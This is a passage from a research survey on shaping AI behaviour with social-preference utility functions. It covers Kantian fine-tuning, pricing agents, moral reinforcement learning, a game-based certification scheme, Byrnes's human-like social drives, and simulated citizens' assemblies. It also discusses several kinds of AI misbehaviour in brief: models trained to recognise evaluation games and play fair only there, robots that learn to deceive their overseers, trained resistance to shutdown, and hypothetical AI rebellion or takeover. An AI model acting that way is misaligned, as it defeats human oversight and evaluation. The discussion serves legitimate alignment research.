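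They also fitted a richer utility function to each model's choices, with an envy weight, a guilt weight and κ. The Kantian agent's κ was 0.41, compared with 0.05 for GPT-4o and a target of 0.5. Its guilt weight was 0.44, down from GPT-4o's 0.61, although the function used to produce its training examples had no guilt weight. The selfish agent, whose weights should all have been zero, had a guilt weight of 0.22 and a κ of 0.17. The training moved GPT-4o towards the target functions, but the model kept much of its earlier behaviour.

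### Car crashes and prices

Lu and colleagues then tested the agents on problems unlike the training games. The first set came from research connected with the Moral Machine, a project on how self-driving cars should behave when a crash is unavoidable. In these problems, a car can stay on course and kill a group of pedestrians, or swerve and kill its passengers. GPT-4o and both trained agents always judged swerving to be the moral choice, as did about three quarters of people.

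Lu and colleagues asked the agents to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely they were to buy a car that saves the most lives. The selfish agent answered 87.5 on average when riding with a co-worker but 20 when riding with a family member. The Kantian agent answered 67 and 66 in the same two cases. The researchers take this as evidence that the selfish agent responds to personal stakes while the Kantian agent applies one rule to everybody.

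The utility functions don't really support that reading. A purely selfish passenger should avoid such a car in both cases, because she is in it herself and her utility function has no term for relatives. The selfish agent also showed almost no interest in a car that protects its passengers. Training explains little of the Kantian agent's consistency, since GPT-4o already gave similar answers of 71 and 66.

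The pricing test is closer to work that companies might give to an agent. Two agents sold competing products for 300 rounds, setting a new price each round. Under the experiment's demand formula, ordinary competition leads to a price of 1.47, and a monopolist owning both firms would charge 1.93. When the instructions stressed long-run profit, pairs of GPT-4o agents ended with an average price of 1.84, selfish pairs with 1.73 and Kantian pairs with 1.64. When the instructions encouraged exploration and noted that undercutting a rival increases sales, the averages were 1.53, 1.48 and 1.44, respectively.

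The Kantian agents' low prices would benefit customers, but the formula predicts that customers would be worse off. Two sellers who ask what would happen if both charged the same price will favour the monopoly price, because it gives them the highest joint profit. With κ = 0.5, two *homo moralis* sellers in a single round would settle at about 1.71, well above the competitive price. Lu and colleagues call the Kantian agents' low prices consistent with a preference for rules that everyone could follow. That explanation holds only if "everyone" includes customers, whom the formula leaves out. A motive that makes sellers considerate towards each other can harm their customers, so it would be a poor standard for judging the market as a whole.

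The results also come from only three runs per pairing. They show that fine-tuning on a few hundred solved games can change how a model sets prices, but they don't show that the utility function explains the direction of the change.

The most striking result was on a test of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The score rose from 0.22 for GPT-4o to 0.84 after fine-tuning. Accuracy on questions that test for social bias also rose, while factual accuracy hardly changed. The jailbreak gain is also open to doubt, because Lu and colleagues report no control model trained on 400 worked problems without moral content. The gain could come from practice in careful reasoning.

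### Rewarding moral choices

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, used reinforcement learning instead of imitation to train a language model on moral objectives. They trained Gemma 2, a small Google model, on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. One reward was utilitarian and added up both players' payoffs, much like the prosocial rewards for agents in grid games. Another was deontological, based on duties rather than results, and penalised the model for defecting against a partner who had just cooperated.

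The rewards could also make a model unlearn a selfish strategy, and some of the moral strategies carried over to other simple two-player, two-action games. These results are direct evidence that a social utility can work as a reward for a language model, but weaker evidence of general moral behaviour, because the new games closely resembled the training game.

An and Du (2026), in *MoralReason*, raise this objection and move from games to written dilemmas. In one, a soldier must decide whether to kill a wounded enemy who will soon be able to fight again. They had another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, reason through 680 dilemmas from the standpoints of utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics (based on what a person of good character would do). In the soldier's dilemma, the utilitarian answer was to kill the enemy, and the other two were to refuse.

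They then trained a separate copy of a small model, Qwen3-4B, on each theory, using 119 dilemmas on which the theories disagreed. Each copy earned 3 points for choosing the action that fitted its theory, and lost 1 point for the other action or 3 for an unclear answer. It could earn up to 2 more points for using words associated with the theory. A wrong choice could therefore score at most 1 point, less than the 3 points for a correct choice with no keywords.

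An and Du tested the models on 50 other dilemmas without mentioning any theory in the instructions. Each score measures how strongly a model favours one theory over the other two, and the three scores add up to 1. Utilitarian training raised the utilitarian score from 0.207 to 0.964. Deontological training raised the deontological score from 0.207 to 0.657 halfway through training, but the score then declined. Training on virtue ethics never raised the virtue ethics score above the untrained model's 0.586.

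An and Du suggest that the model already leaned towards virtue ethics and so had little to gain. But a score of 0.586 leaves plenty of room for improvement, and an initial leaning does not explain why the score fell during training. Virtue ethics may be harder to reduce to a correct action and a list of keywords.

The two successes also look somewhat better than they should, because An and Du chose the best checkpoint in each training run by its score on the test dilemmas. Claude Sonnet 4 decided which action each theory favours, so a high score shows agreement with that model's interpretation of the theory. MoralReason is evidence about social utility functions only by analogy, because its reward depends on a label attached to each action, and nobody in the dilemmas has a payoff that the model could weigh against another person's.

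### Using games to measure a model and then to train it

In *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, Chen, Hansen and Lu propose turning their team's method into a system of oversight. An evaluator first has the model play the team's games in different roles and with different payoffs, then fits a utility function to its choices. The function's weights describe the model in the same terms as human subjects and predict its choices under new payoffs. If the weights are unsuitable, the developer picks a better utility function, uses it to solve a new set of games and trains the model on the solutions.

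The right utility function would depend on the model's job. Chen and colleagues suggest trust games for a model that manages other people's money and repeated pricing games for one that sells to consumers. They see this approach as useful because courts, regulators and the public could examine the choice of function and argue about it. They don't claim that Kantian reasoning is the correct morality.

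The evaluator would then test the trained model in settings outside the original games and certify it for a particular use. A change to the model, its instructions or its tools would require a new test. Developers whose models passed could receive some legal protection if those models later caused harm, and insurers might demand a certificate before covering risky systems.

A company could try to cheat by training its model to recognise the standard games and play them fairly. Chen and colleagues would vary the payoffs and the cover story, and look for models that play fair whatever the stakes. They would treat deliberate evasion like the devices some carmakers used to cheat on emissions tests.

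The measurements need to become more reliable first. Chen and colleagues report a guilt weight of 0.67 and an envy weight of 0.18 for GPT-4o, citing the 2025 version of the experiment. The 2026 version reports 0.61 and 0.035. People in the same games have an envy weight of 0.16, so GPT-4o's is about the same as theirs in the 2025 version but less than a quarter of it in the 2026 version. Fitting the function also requires an assumption about random error, because researchers cannot separate preferences from mistakes using choices alone.

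Chen and colleagues accept that a good fit to the original games proves little and that a profile is useful only if it predicts behaviour elsewhere. The ultimatum results are discouraging. The agents were trained on examples from a utility function under which they should accept every offer, but they stopped accepting every offer in a game only slightly different from the one used in training.

### From choices to other behaviour

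Market agents also write, negotiate in words and carry out long tasks, so a preference that appears only in multiple-choice games would be of limited use. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether the preferences models express in choices affect the quality of their work. They asked seven language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving different numbers of people from different countries or adopting different policies. They then fitted a utility function to each model's answers, using a method from Mazeika and colleagues (2025), who also retrained a model to match a simulated citizens' assembly. The functions predicted new choices with 94 percent accuracy.

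Zhou and Ackerman then gave each model writing tasks framed as competitions. The models wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and translated from Chinese into English. Zhou and Ackerman told each model that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its entry won. The model had ranked this outcome high in one version of the task and low in the other. A panel of three language models compared the two entries without knowing which version each came from.

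Entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2 percent of the comparisons, which is no better than chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect. The prospect of saving a thousand lives did not improve the writing. On the essay task, the result was the same when the models could reason before answering.

Entries won 76.8 percent of comparisons when the instructions simply urged the model to make an effort, which shows that the models could write better and that the judges could detect the improvement. Promised outcomes could also affect the results. When winning would fund something plainly harmful, entries won only 40.5 percent of comparisons against those with no outcome attached. Zhou and Ackerman also cite Slama and colleagues (2026), who found that models' preferences did match their advice on donations and their refusals.

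This finding applies directly to the measurement part of Chen's proposal, because a coherent utility function can predict choices very well and still fail to predict behaviour in a different kind of task. It applies to the training part only by analogy, because Zhou and Ackerman studied preferences that nobody had deliberately trained into the models, and training might create a stronger link between choices and other behaviour. They also did not test the most advanced models.

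Research on training in general suggests that the content of the examples affects how broadly a model applies what it learns. Chen and colleagues cite Betley and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned models to write insecure code and found that they also behaved worse in unrelated areas. Narrow training can thus have wide effects that the trainers may not intend.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) compared several ways of improving the behaviour of older versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model. Training on cases similar to a test raised the score on that test but did not help in separate audits. Training the model to advise people on ethical dilemmas worked better, and cut the model's misbehaviour on a set of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on documents explaining how Claude should act and why also helped, as did training on stories about AI systems behaving well.

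*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in small models. Training them on the reason for a behaviour carried over to new situations better than training on examples alone. The behaviours were putting final answers in a box, showing concern for animals and resisting shutdown. Resisting shutdown is undesirable, so wider transfer helps only when the trained behaviour is good.

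Neither study used a utility function, so both bear on social preferences only by analogy. Lu and colleagues included reasoning in their examples, but only calculations for a single game, with no explanation of why an agent should care what would happen if everyone acted alike. They also didn't test a version without the reasoning, so their results can't establish whether the calculations helped the model generalize the lesson.

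## Building reward functions from human social drives

The utility functions described so far summarise how adults choose after years of dealing with other people. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher at Astera, starts instead with the signals that teach people to care about one another. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he argues that the human brain has a reward function whose social parts sometimes produce kindness. He wants designers of a future AI to study those parts before they write its reward function, but not to copy everything, because human social instincts also include bloodlust and status-seeking.

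Byrnes's proposal is for a hypothetical system he calls brain-like artificial general intelligence. He imagines that researchers have worked out how the cortex produces intelligence and built a powerful reinforcement learner on the same principles. In this scenario, the system pursues its reward with no concern for people, and the programmers want to know what reward function to write instead. Other groups will probably build their own versions within a year or two. Language models raise a different problem. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), Byrnes writes that they already behave somewhat as if they wanted approval, because they imitate people. He takes no position on whether this would last in more powerful models.

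### Drives and learned values

In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes defines an innate drive as a brain circuit that causes reward signals. A desire is something a person has learned to want because the idea of it was active just before a reward. Hunger is a drive, while wanting to return to a particular restaurant is a desire. The brain keeps updating desires and drops those that stop predicting reward.

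A drive is therefore an input to the learning that produces a person's values. The same drive can lead to very different values. Someone who wants admiration may become honest or ruthless, depending on which trait the people around them admire. *Endogenous alignment* similarly argues that parents can use rewards and punishments to teach children not to hit, but only because children have instincts that make such teaching work.

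When economists fit a guilt weight to someone's choices, they measure a result of that person's learning and history. A designer who puts the same weight in an agent's reward function uses it to train a different learner with a different history, so it may not lead to the same behaviour.

Byrnes told a commenter that he no longer considers envy a social instinct. Seeing Sally drink juice reminds a boy who loves juice of what he can't have, but an empty space in his lunch bag would frustrate him in the same way. His envy becomes social only when he starts to blame Sally. If Byrnes is right, the envy weight α may predict people's choices well even though no drive in the brain corresponds to it.

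### Four social rewards

Byrnes proposes that much of human social motivation comes from a single circuit that responds to how another person seems to feel. The circuit's effect depends on whether that person seems like a friend or an enemy, and on whether they are thinking about you.

| | They are not thinking about you | They are thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: their pleasure feels good and their suffering feels bad | Approval Reward: it feels good when they like you or what you are doing |
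| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: their suffering feels good | Provocation Reward: picking a fight with them feels good |

The reward is stronger when the other person seems important, and it changes sign when that person starts to seem like an enemy. Their getting ahead does not change the sign by itself, so the circuit is closer to Charness and Rabin's reciprocity term than to Fehr and Schmidt's envy term.

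The circuit can also respond to a thought. Byrnes compares this to fear of a spider, which doesn't stop when you close your eyes, because the brain treats a hidden spider much like a visible one. In the same way, imagining that a friend is happy or thinks well of you can produce a real reward signal.

A designer could remove both enemy rewards by fixing the setting at "friend". Byrnes favours this for practical reasons, separate from the philosophical case for refusing to count malicious preferences. An AI without spite could still stop a bully, because it would sympathise with the victim and could plan. But he isn't sure that the change would be free of side effects. He thinks people understand others partly by briefly simulating their feelings, and an AI that lacked a major emotion might do this badly. It might need a little spite, perhaps only during training. One commenter doubted that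 designers could separate the friend and enemy sides at all, and expected a more capable system to resist the attempt.

Removing the enemy rewards may also affect how an AI enforces norms. In *Social drives 2* (2025), Byrnes argues that people punish rule-breakers partly to win approval from those who value the rule. A commenter objected that this explanation works only if everyone already sees punishment as a sign of support for a rule, so approval can't explain how punishment began.

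Byrnes replied that enforcement begins with ordinary conflict. If Alice wants pizza and her sister Beth argues for sushi, Beth is making Alice's evening worse, so Alice gets angry and starts to treat her as an enemy. Onlookers learn that anger shows what people value, and they can use it to win approval. The commenter found this plausible, but the explanation relies on the two rewards that Byrnes would remove. An AI without those rewards could copy enforcement from people, but it would lack the motive that he thinks starts it.

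### Why sympathy needs approval

Sympathy Reward makes an agent want people to feel pleasure, whether or not they would choose it. Byrnes thinks a superintelligence with only this reward might strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips, or kill everyone and fill the universe with matter arranged to feel bliss. People feel a weaker version of this desire, for instance when tempted to slip an antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink.

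Sympathy can also lead people to ignore suffering. Because a friend's pain is unpleasant to watch, a person can get relief by looking away or deciding that the friend is fine. Peysakhovich and Lerer's prosocial agents could not do this, since their reward included the partner's actual score. But an agent whose reward depends on its own impression of how others feel can raise its reward by changing that impression.

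*The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* suggests a different reward target. It proposes that people often enjoy doing what they expect others, even strangers, to want. An agent with a similar drive would have a reason not to drug someone who objects.

Byrnes looks to Approval Reward for this restraint. Most people would be appalled by forced bliss, so an agent that cares what they would think has a reason to reject the plan. Byrnes guesses that some people imagine how they look to others as often as 10,000 times a day. Each time, they get a small reward if people they admire would like what they are doing, and he thinks this reward is often what we call pride. Over time, they come to value honesty and respect for other people's wishes, even when they are alone.

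If a programmer secretly presses a reward button whenever a robot follows the rules, Byrnes expects the robot to learn to want to be noticed following them, and to deceive people when that works better. The programmer can reward only behaviour they see, whereas Approval Reward responds to a person's thoughts, so a plan to cheat can feel bad while the person is still considering it.

The desire for approval also makes people take credit they don't deserve, hide their mistakes and flatter the powerful. An AI that wanted admiration above all might brainwash people into admiring it.

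### What the account rests on

Neuroscience supports the general picture better than it supports the four rewards. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* praises Byrnes for dividing the brain into one system that learns from experience and another, mostly hardwired, that sets goals and reward signals. The social circuit is his hypothesis about the hardwired system. He suggests that two groups of neurons represent "friend" and "enemy" and suppress each other, much as known groups do for hunger and fullness. As far as Byrnes knows, nobody has found the "friend" and "enemy" groups.

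Byrnes's claims about pride and honesty rest mainly on introspection and everyday observation. A commenter on *Social drives 1* worried that he was adding parts to the theory to fit each new case, and suggested experiments, including one on whether stage fright grows with the number of people looking at the speaker. Byrnes replied that he could explain a link between stage fright and eye contact in either direction. Looking at the audience might cause fear, or frightened speakers might avoid looking. He acknowledged the danger of inventing explanations after the fact. If a theory can explain either result, everyday examples that fit it are weak evidence for it.

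Readers of *6 reasons* raised a similar problem. Byrnes had written that people who save for a car are usually rewarded immediately by pride in their plan. One commenter thought this concept was broad enough to explain almost any action. When another reader made a related complaint, Byrnes answered that approval is only one of dozens of drives. A hungry person may go out to buy food even though it embarrasses them, in which case the desire for approval works against the plan.

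Scholars also disagree about where norms come from. Cadenas (2023), in *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution*, argues that approval and disapproval have acted as reinforcement since early in human history. Emotion Researcher's *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes a rival view that people have psychological mechanisms dedicated to learning, following and enforcing norms. If that view is correct, an AI with Approval Reward might want to be liked but lack much of what makes people follow rules.

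Other critics think a capable mind would become considerate without any special reward. One argued that humans are our only example of general intelligence and are mostly social, so treating ruthlessness as the default is strange. Byrnes replied that algorithms designed to find whatever actions maximise an objective are ruthless unless a programmer prevents it. He also thinks compassion is separable from intelligence, since about 1 percent of people are sociopaths and the rest can understand their enemies' feelings without sympathising. These examples support his case for building compassion into AI, but they also show how easily people stop feeling it.

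Another commenter suggested that seeking approval is simply sensible in an uncertain world, where anybody might need help later. Byrnes answered that an agent that follows a rule because the rule is useful will learn when to drop it, just as he has learned when he can go without boots in the snow. This is a serious problem if the agent is powerful enough that it no longer needs people's help.

### Who the AI cares about

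Even if the rewards work as intended, they might apply to the wrong things. An AI might be as indifferent to people as most people are to bacteria, or it might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Humans also vary in what they care about, since some care about flies and many have felt nothing for slaves. Byrnes thinks human brains have built-in detectors for faces, voices and ways of moving, and that experience and culture then widen or narrow the range of things a person cares about.

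Byrnes would tune an AI's detectors to respond to people but not animals. The AI would then treat animals well only to the extent that people wanted it to, so the designer would settle a moral question by choosing what the detectors respond to.

A commenter pointed out that the circle of concern could also have degrees. An AI might care about everyone but give so little weight to distant people or political opponents that it would sacrifice them for a small gain to people closer to it, for example in the name of national security.

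Rewarding approval also raises the question of whose approval matters. A commenter on *6 reasons* observed that birds have preferences but we don't want their approval, and that a superintelligence might regard us the same way. Byrnes replied that nobody could settle this without a much more detailed design. His 2026 post suggests using video classifiers to choose the people whose approval the AI wants.

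### Good behaviour without equals

People usually deal with others who can catch and shame them, but a superintelligence might not. Byrnes wrote a dialogue in which a pessimist and an optimist debate what would follow.

The pessimist argues that honesty depends on fear of exposure. When Byrnes is tempted to lie, he pictures himself getting caught. A superintelligence could find lies that nobody would ever discover, so this fear wouldn't stop it from telling them. The optimist replies that people also care about the opinion of judges who can't catch them, such as Jesus or a cartoon character. An AI can't brainwash a cartoon character into liking it, so pride in such a judge's approval gives it no reason to seize power.

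The pessimist answers that pride needs occasional contact with real people, and that those with unchecked power often go wrong. The optimist mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore and in Byrnes's view stayed sane and humble through 30 years of great, though not absolute, power. The optimist also considers Byrnes's own honesty. Byrnes worries about being caught in a lie even when the listener wouldn't mind, yet he hardly minds annoying people by disagreeing in public if he is confident that he's right. He concludes that he is protecting his image of himself as honest and correct, and that virtue can survive a great imbalance of power, but only if designers set up the motives correctly.

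The evidence for this is one man's introspection and the example of one politician. In *Social drives 2*, Byrnes is more cautious, saying that approval discourages secret wrongdoing at least in the short term, though perhaps only slightly. A commenter on *6 reasons* also reported an experience that counts against the cartoon example. They deliberately replaced their imagined judge with a fictional character they chose, and then began to feel proud of selfish acts. This is only an anecdote, but an AI that can modify itself could make the same change more easily.

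### Outcomes against virtues

Another worry is that the two rewards would conflict. Sympathy gives the AI a goal about the future, while approval gives it standards for how to act now. Byrnes's pessimist expects the goal to override the standards. An AI that wanted universal bliss but also wanted to respect social norms could gradually shift the norms until they permitted universal bliss, without ever breaking a norm or even intending the change.

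The optimist replies that an AI with foresight would notice the pattern and disapprove of it. The pessimist objects that virtues were supposed to be safe because they don't aim at outcomes, but the optimist now relies on them to protect the distant future. The optimist answers that people judge their lives as a whole, and see being cooperative today and helping to bring about a good future as parts of the same story. The pessimist points out that the two will still sometimes conflict.

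The optimist then argues that Sympathy Reward should, at some intermediate strength, influence the AI without overriding everything else. An extremely strong reward would make the AI force bliss on everyone, and an extremely weak one would have no effect. The pessimist accepts this with reservations, and notes that nobody knows the right strength.

A small change in a weight can change behaviour abruptly, as it does for the Fehr-Schmidt dictator, and this weakens the argument. Byrnes concludes only that the problem isn't unsolvable in principle. He also considers whether human culture may be drifting slowly towards forced bliss, in which case the human example wouldn't prove that the balance can last.

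### Putting the rewards into a machine

Nobody has built Approval Reward into an AI of this kind, and Byrnes says nobody yet knows how. He sketches what it would take in a 2026 post.

The AI would need concepts of human emotions that its reward function could detect. It could have similar emotions and learn to recognise them in others, or it could watch many videos of people until it formed the concepts, which programmers could then find and label inside the AI. Byrnes leans towards the second method, but there is no full model of human emotions to guide the labelling.

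The AI would also have to use these concepts when it thought about people, so programmers would add face and speech detectors and reward it for paying attention to people. Videos might then be enough to produce sympathy, but approval would require live conversation, in which people reacted to what the AI itself had done.

Training an AI on labels of good and bad leads to a dilemma. If the AI keeps learning from the labels, it will eventually meet situations, such as those created by new technology, where the labels no longer match what the designers meant. If it stops learning from them, what it learned earlier loses its meaning as its understanding of the world changes.

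Byrnes sees a similar dilemma about values. If designers fix a value such as the wrongness of torture, they rule out moral growth and make the system brittle, but if they leave it open, they can't predict what the AI will want after radical changes in knowledge. He finds every option unappealing, but mostly favours continued learning and open values, because human societies already live that way. He also hopes the AI would use foresight to protect the values it cared about.

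### An adviser that disagrees

For now, Byrnes tentatively recommends an AI that tries to understand the dangers of superintelligence and tells people what it finds. He calls it a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd". He expects the plan to fail, but thinks the alternatives are worse.

To make an AI honest, Byrnes would rely mainly on an innate dislike of confusion and delight in understanding, rather than on people's praise. An AI that wanted someone's approval could earn it through honesty or flattery. Both would lead the person to express approval, so the AI would probably learn to seem honest. People who love wine tend to admire other wine lovers and then take pride in being one. Byrnes hopes that an AI that loved understanding would similarly admire people who explain things clearly and take pride in doing so itself. He bases this on his own temperament and says he is still unsure about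 parts of the mechanism.

People might ignore such an adviser, or find it so persuasive that they believe its mistakes. It would also have to care about the future enough to give good advice, but not so much that it might escape and act on its own.

Some researchers doubt that an AI needs human-like motives. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* that an AI's motives only have to produce safe behaviour in the dangerous situations it actually meets. He admits that an AI with long-term goals might still find a harmful strategy that its other principles happen to allow.

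A commenter on Byrnes's 2026 post proposed making AIs averse to risk, so that they would prefer a small, certain payment to a gamble on taking over, whatever else they valued. Byrnes replied that an AI that cares so much about a certain payment would also be tempted to tell people what they want to hear. If a rebellion had a 50 percent chance of success, giving honest advice about preventing a catastrophe would be a worse bet for the AI than rebelling, unless people were more than 50 percent likely to accept the advice. The commenter agreed that this was a flaw but thought people could avoid it by letting trusted AIs act without approval. Byrnes answered that an AI free to act alone could take whatever it wanted without risk, so people's safety would again depend on its other values.

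## Using a population's judgments as the target

Byrnes wants an AI to care about people's approval, but he leaves open whose approval it should seek. The same question arises when choosing a target for any system that affects many people. If designers choose one person's utility function, the system applies that person's preferences to everyone else. If they choose a textbook function, they still have to set its weights, and a function of payoffs alone does not account for who did the work. They could instead ask the people affected what they consider fair and use the answers as the target.

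Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) defend this approach in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*. They argue that whoever chooses the goal of an all-powerful system in effect chooses the future, so if humanity should choose its own future, it should choose the goal. For a system with only local effects, they would consult only the people it affects. They acknowledge that people want different things and that some rule must therefore combine many judgments into one decision, but they take no position on which rule is right.

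There are also practical reasons to consult a wider range of people. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) expect that doing so would make designers less likely to miss something important and the public more likely to accept the result.

### A simulated citizens' assembly

A citizens' assembly is a group of people, chosen by lot to resemble the wider population, who discuss a contested issue and look for agreement. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to give a language model the preferences of such an assembly. They had fitted utility functions to models' choices, and some of these functions alarmed them. For instance, GPT-4o's implied that one atheist's life was worth about ten Christian lives. The researchers call deliberately replacing such preferences "utility control".

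Another language model, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, played all the citizens in this assembly. For each question, the researchers drew six profiles from US census data, with details such as age, occupation, income and state, and randomly assigned each citizen to the Democratic or Republican party. The model then answered as each of the six, choosing between two outcomes from a list of 373.

If four of the six citizens preferred outcome A, the training target was a 67 percent chance of answering A. Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, to minimise

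$$-p\log P(A) - (1-p)\log P(B)$$

where p is the share of citizens who preferred A and P(A) is the model's probability of answering A. This loss is smallest when P(A) equals p. A second term kept the model's internal activity close to the original, to preserve its other abilities. After training on about 10,200 questions, the model agreed with the assembly's majority on 90.6 percent of 2,550 new questions, up from 73.2 percent. Its political bias also fell.

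The experiment shows that a developer can move a model's stated preferences towards a chosen target. It gives much less evidence about whether this target matched what Americans think. The citizens never talked to one another, although discussion is a large part of what a real assembly does. The instructions also differed by party, with Democrats told not to assume far-left views and Republicans told not to assume moderate ones. Six votes is also a very small sample. If 60 percent of a population prefers A, a random sample of six produces a majority for A only 54 percent of the time, and a majority for B 18 percent of the time.

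This experiment combines all three uses of a preference model. It uses simulated citizens to describe people, takes their votes as the standard, and fine-tunes a model to adopt that standard as its own preferences. A mistake in the simulated citizens' description of people therefore ends up in the fine-tuned model's preferences.

A comparison between models and real people suggests that such mistakes are likely. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) used the answers of 150 people who had imagined being one of four pirates dividing ten pieces of treasure. Each person saw what the items were worth to them and said whether their share was acceptable or whether they would swap it for another pirate's. Seven language models answered the same questions and matched the individual human answers 55 to 67 percent of the time. More capable models did no better. GPT-5.6-Terra matched 61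 percent, while the small model Phi-4 matched 67 percent.

People disagree, so no single set of answers could match them all, but the models also differed from people in consistent ways. Most models rejected many shares that people accepted. Most also never made a swap that helped another pirate but left them worse off, though a substantial fraction of people did. When Han and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-4 on the human answers, it improved on some questions by copying the most common answer, and lost the spread of opinion. They think the data set was too small for it to do better. Their models were not answering as people with given census profiles, so the result bears only indirectly on the simulated assembly, but it is a good reason to check simulated citizens against real ones before relying on them.

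### A redistribution rule that wins votes

An earlier project did use real voters. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained an AI to design a rule for sharing money that players would vote for. They wanted to avoid having AI researchers, who may be biased or unrepresentative, choose the objective.

Four players receive coins in each of ten rounds. One player gets ten coins, and the other three each get the same number, between two and ten. Everyone decides how much to put into a common fund, which grows by 60 percent before a rule divides it. Suppose the rich player puts in five of her ten coins, while the others have two each and put in both. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6. The three familiar rules that Koster and colleagues used for comparison would divide it as follows.

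| Rule | Basis for division | Rich player gets | Each poorer player gets |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Strict egalitarian | Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian | Coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | Fraction of one's own coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Equal shares encourage free-riding, because a player gets back only 0.4 of each coin she contributes. The libertarian rule removes that problem but preserves the initial inequality. The liberal egalitarian rule rewards effort, but the rich player here gets back only half of the five coins she puts in, so she has little reason to keep contributing.

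To search for something more popular, the team trained neural networks to imitate the play of earlier participants. They also needed a model of how people vote. In pilot games, the best predictor was a player's payout relative to her starting coins. If R is the total of this ratio over a game, the simulated player votes for rule A over rule B with probability

$$p(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-1.4\,(R_A - R_B)}}$$

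A reinforcement learning agent then adjusted the payouts to win as many simulated votes as possible. It arrived at a rule close to the liberal egalitarian one, except that players who contributed less than about half their coins got almost nothing back.

New groups of people played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival, then voted on which to play again. The AI's rule won 66.2 percent of votes against strict egalitarianism, 60.8 percent against the libertarian rule and 54.5 percent against the liberal egalitarian rule. It had no reliable advantage over the liberal egalitarian rule when starting coins were most unequal (47.4 percent). It also won 62.4 percent against human referees, who had practised for about an hour and earned £2 for each vote.

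These votes measure popularity, which is not quite the same as a judgment of fairness. The voting model contains no term for anyone else's payout, so the AI was optimizing for the votes of players modeled as caring only about their own returns. It also had more to gain by giving coins to poorer players, because an extra coin raises the ratio by 0.5 for a player who starts with two coins but by only 0.1 for one who starts with ten.

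Even so, the AI could not just take from the rich player. In another version, the team trained it with simulated players who rationally maximised their own winnings, instead of imitations of people. The resulting rule paid mainly the poorer players. When real people played under it, the rich players soon stopped contributing and everyone ended up worse off, and 57.2 percent of participants preferred the rule trained on human behaviour. A system trained to win votes could still sacrifice a minority if the majority didn't need the minority's money, as it did in this game, and Koster and colleagues suggest adding protections for minorities to the objective.

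Later work by much of the same team trained an AI to maximise players' total earnings instead of their votes. In *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024), the AI shares out a common pool of money that survives only if players pay some of it back. In tests with real people, players earned about 150 percent more in total than under the best of three simple rules, and their earnings were more equal. The researchers then studied the AI's policy and wrote a simpler version that they could explain. It performed about as well, and players liked it more. So people may prefer a different rule from the one that maximises total earnings, even when both leave them about equally well off.

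### Letting a language model decide

Consulting people takes time and money, so a developer may want to let a language model decide what is fair instead. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, October 2025) tested how 20 models make such decisions. Each model assigned tasks to 12 smaller language models of unequal ability over roughly 100 rounds. The benchmark treats each task as a job opportunity that benefits its recipient.

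Efficiency is the number of tasks solved relative to their cost. Fairness is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, so equal numbers of tasks score 1. The overall score is the product of the two, which penalises an allocator that does very badly on either. Shi and colleagues also scored some simple rules. The table shows four of the models and three of the rules.

| Allocator | Fairness | Efficiency | Overall score |
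|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (best model) | 0.594 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.637 | 47.6 | 28.5 |
| Hunyuan-TurboS | 0.446 | 69.5 | 28.1 |
| GPT-5-High (worst model) | 0.415 | 44.3 | 18.0 |
| Rule: choose whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
| Rule: choose among the most efficient | 0.250 | 122.2 | 31.2 |
| Rule: choose at random | 0.817 | 33.8 | 27.6 |

The simple fairness and efficiency rules each outscored all 20 models, and choosing at random beat 15 of them. Shi and colleagues conclude that most models strongly favour total output over equality. The figures only partly support this. A committed utilitarian would have come much closer to the efficiency rule's 122. Kimi-K2 was also both fairer and more efficient than GPT-5-High, so GPT-5-High's inequality was not simply a trade-off for higher output. Shi and colleagues found that models such as GPT-5 relied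 too much on initial ability ratings and too little on how recipients performed. Such poor judgment of people's abilities would produce inequality whatever the model valued.

The models' choices also changed easily with the prompt. When DeepSeek-V3 had to explain each decision in a single sentence, its fairness fell from 0.59 to 0.45. Threatening models with penalties for inequality raised fairness by 0.08 on average and lowered efficiency by about 6 points. Han and colleagues similarly found that the standard of fairness a model applied depended mostly on what it was asked to decide. If a developer leaves fairness to the model, how fair its choices are will therefore depend partly on how the instructions are worded.

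The benchmark has no human judgments for comparison, and its overall score depends on a choice about how much fairness should count relative to efficiency. Of the 20 models, Hunyuan-TurboS would rank first on efficiency alone, and Kimi-K2 would rank first on fairness alone.

### Who gets asked

Studies that consult or imitate people have drawn on narrow groups. Koster and colleagues recruited online workers in Britain and the United States. Han and colleagues' human answers came mostly from the United States and Canada. The simulated assembly contained only Americans, none of them independents.

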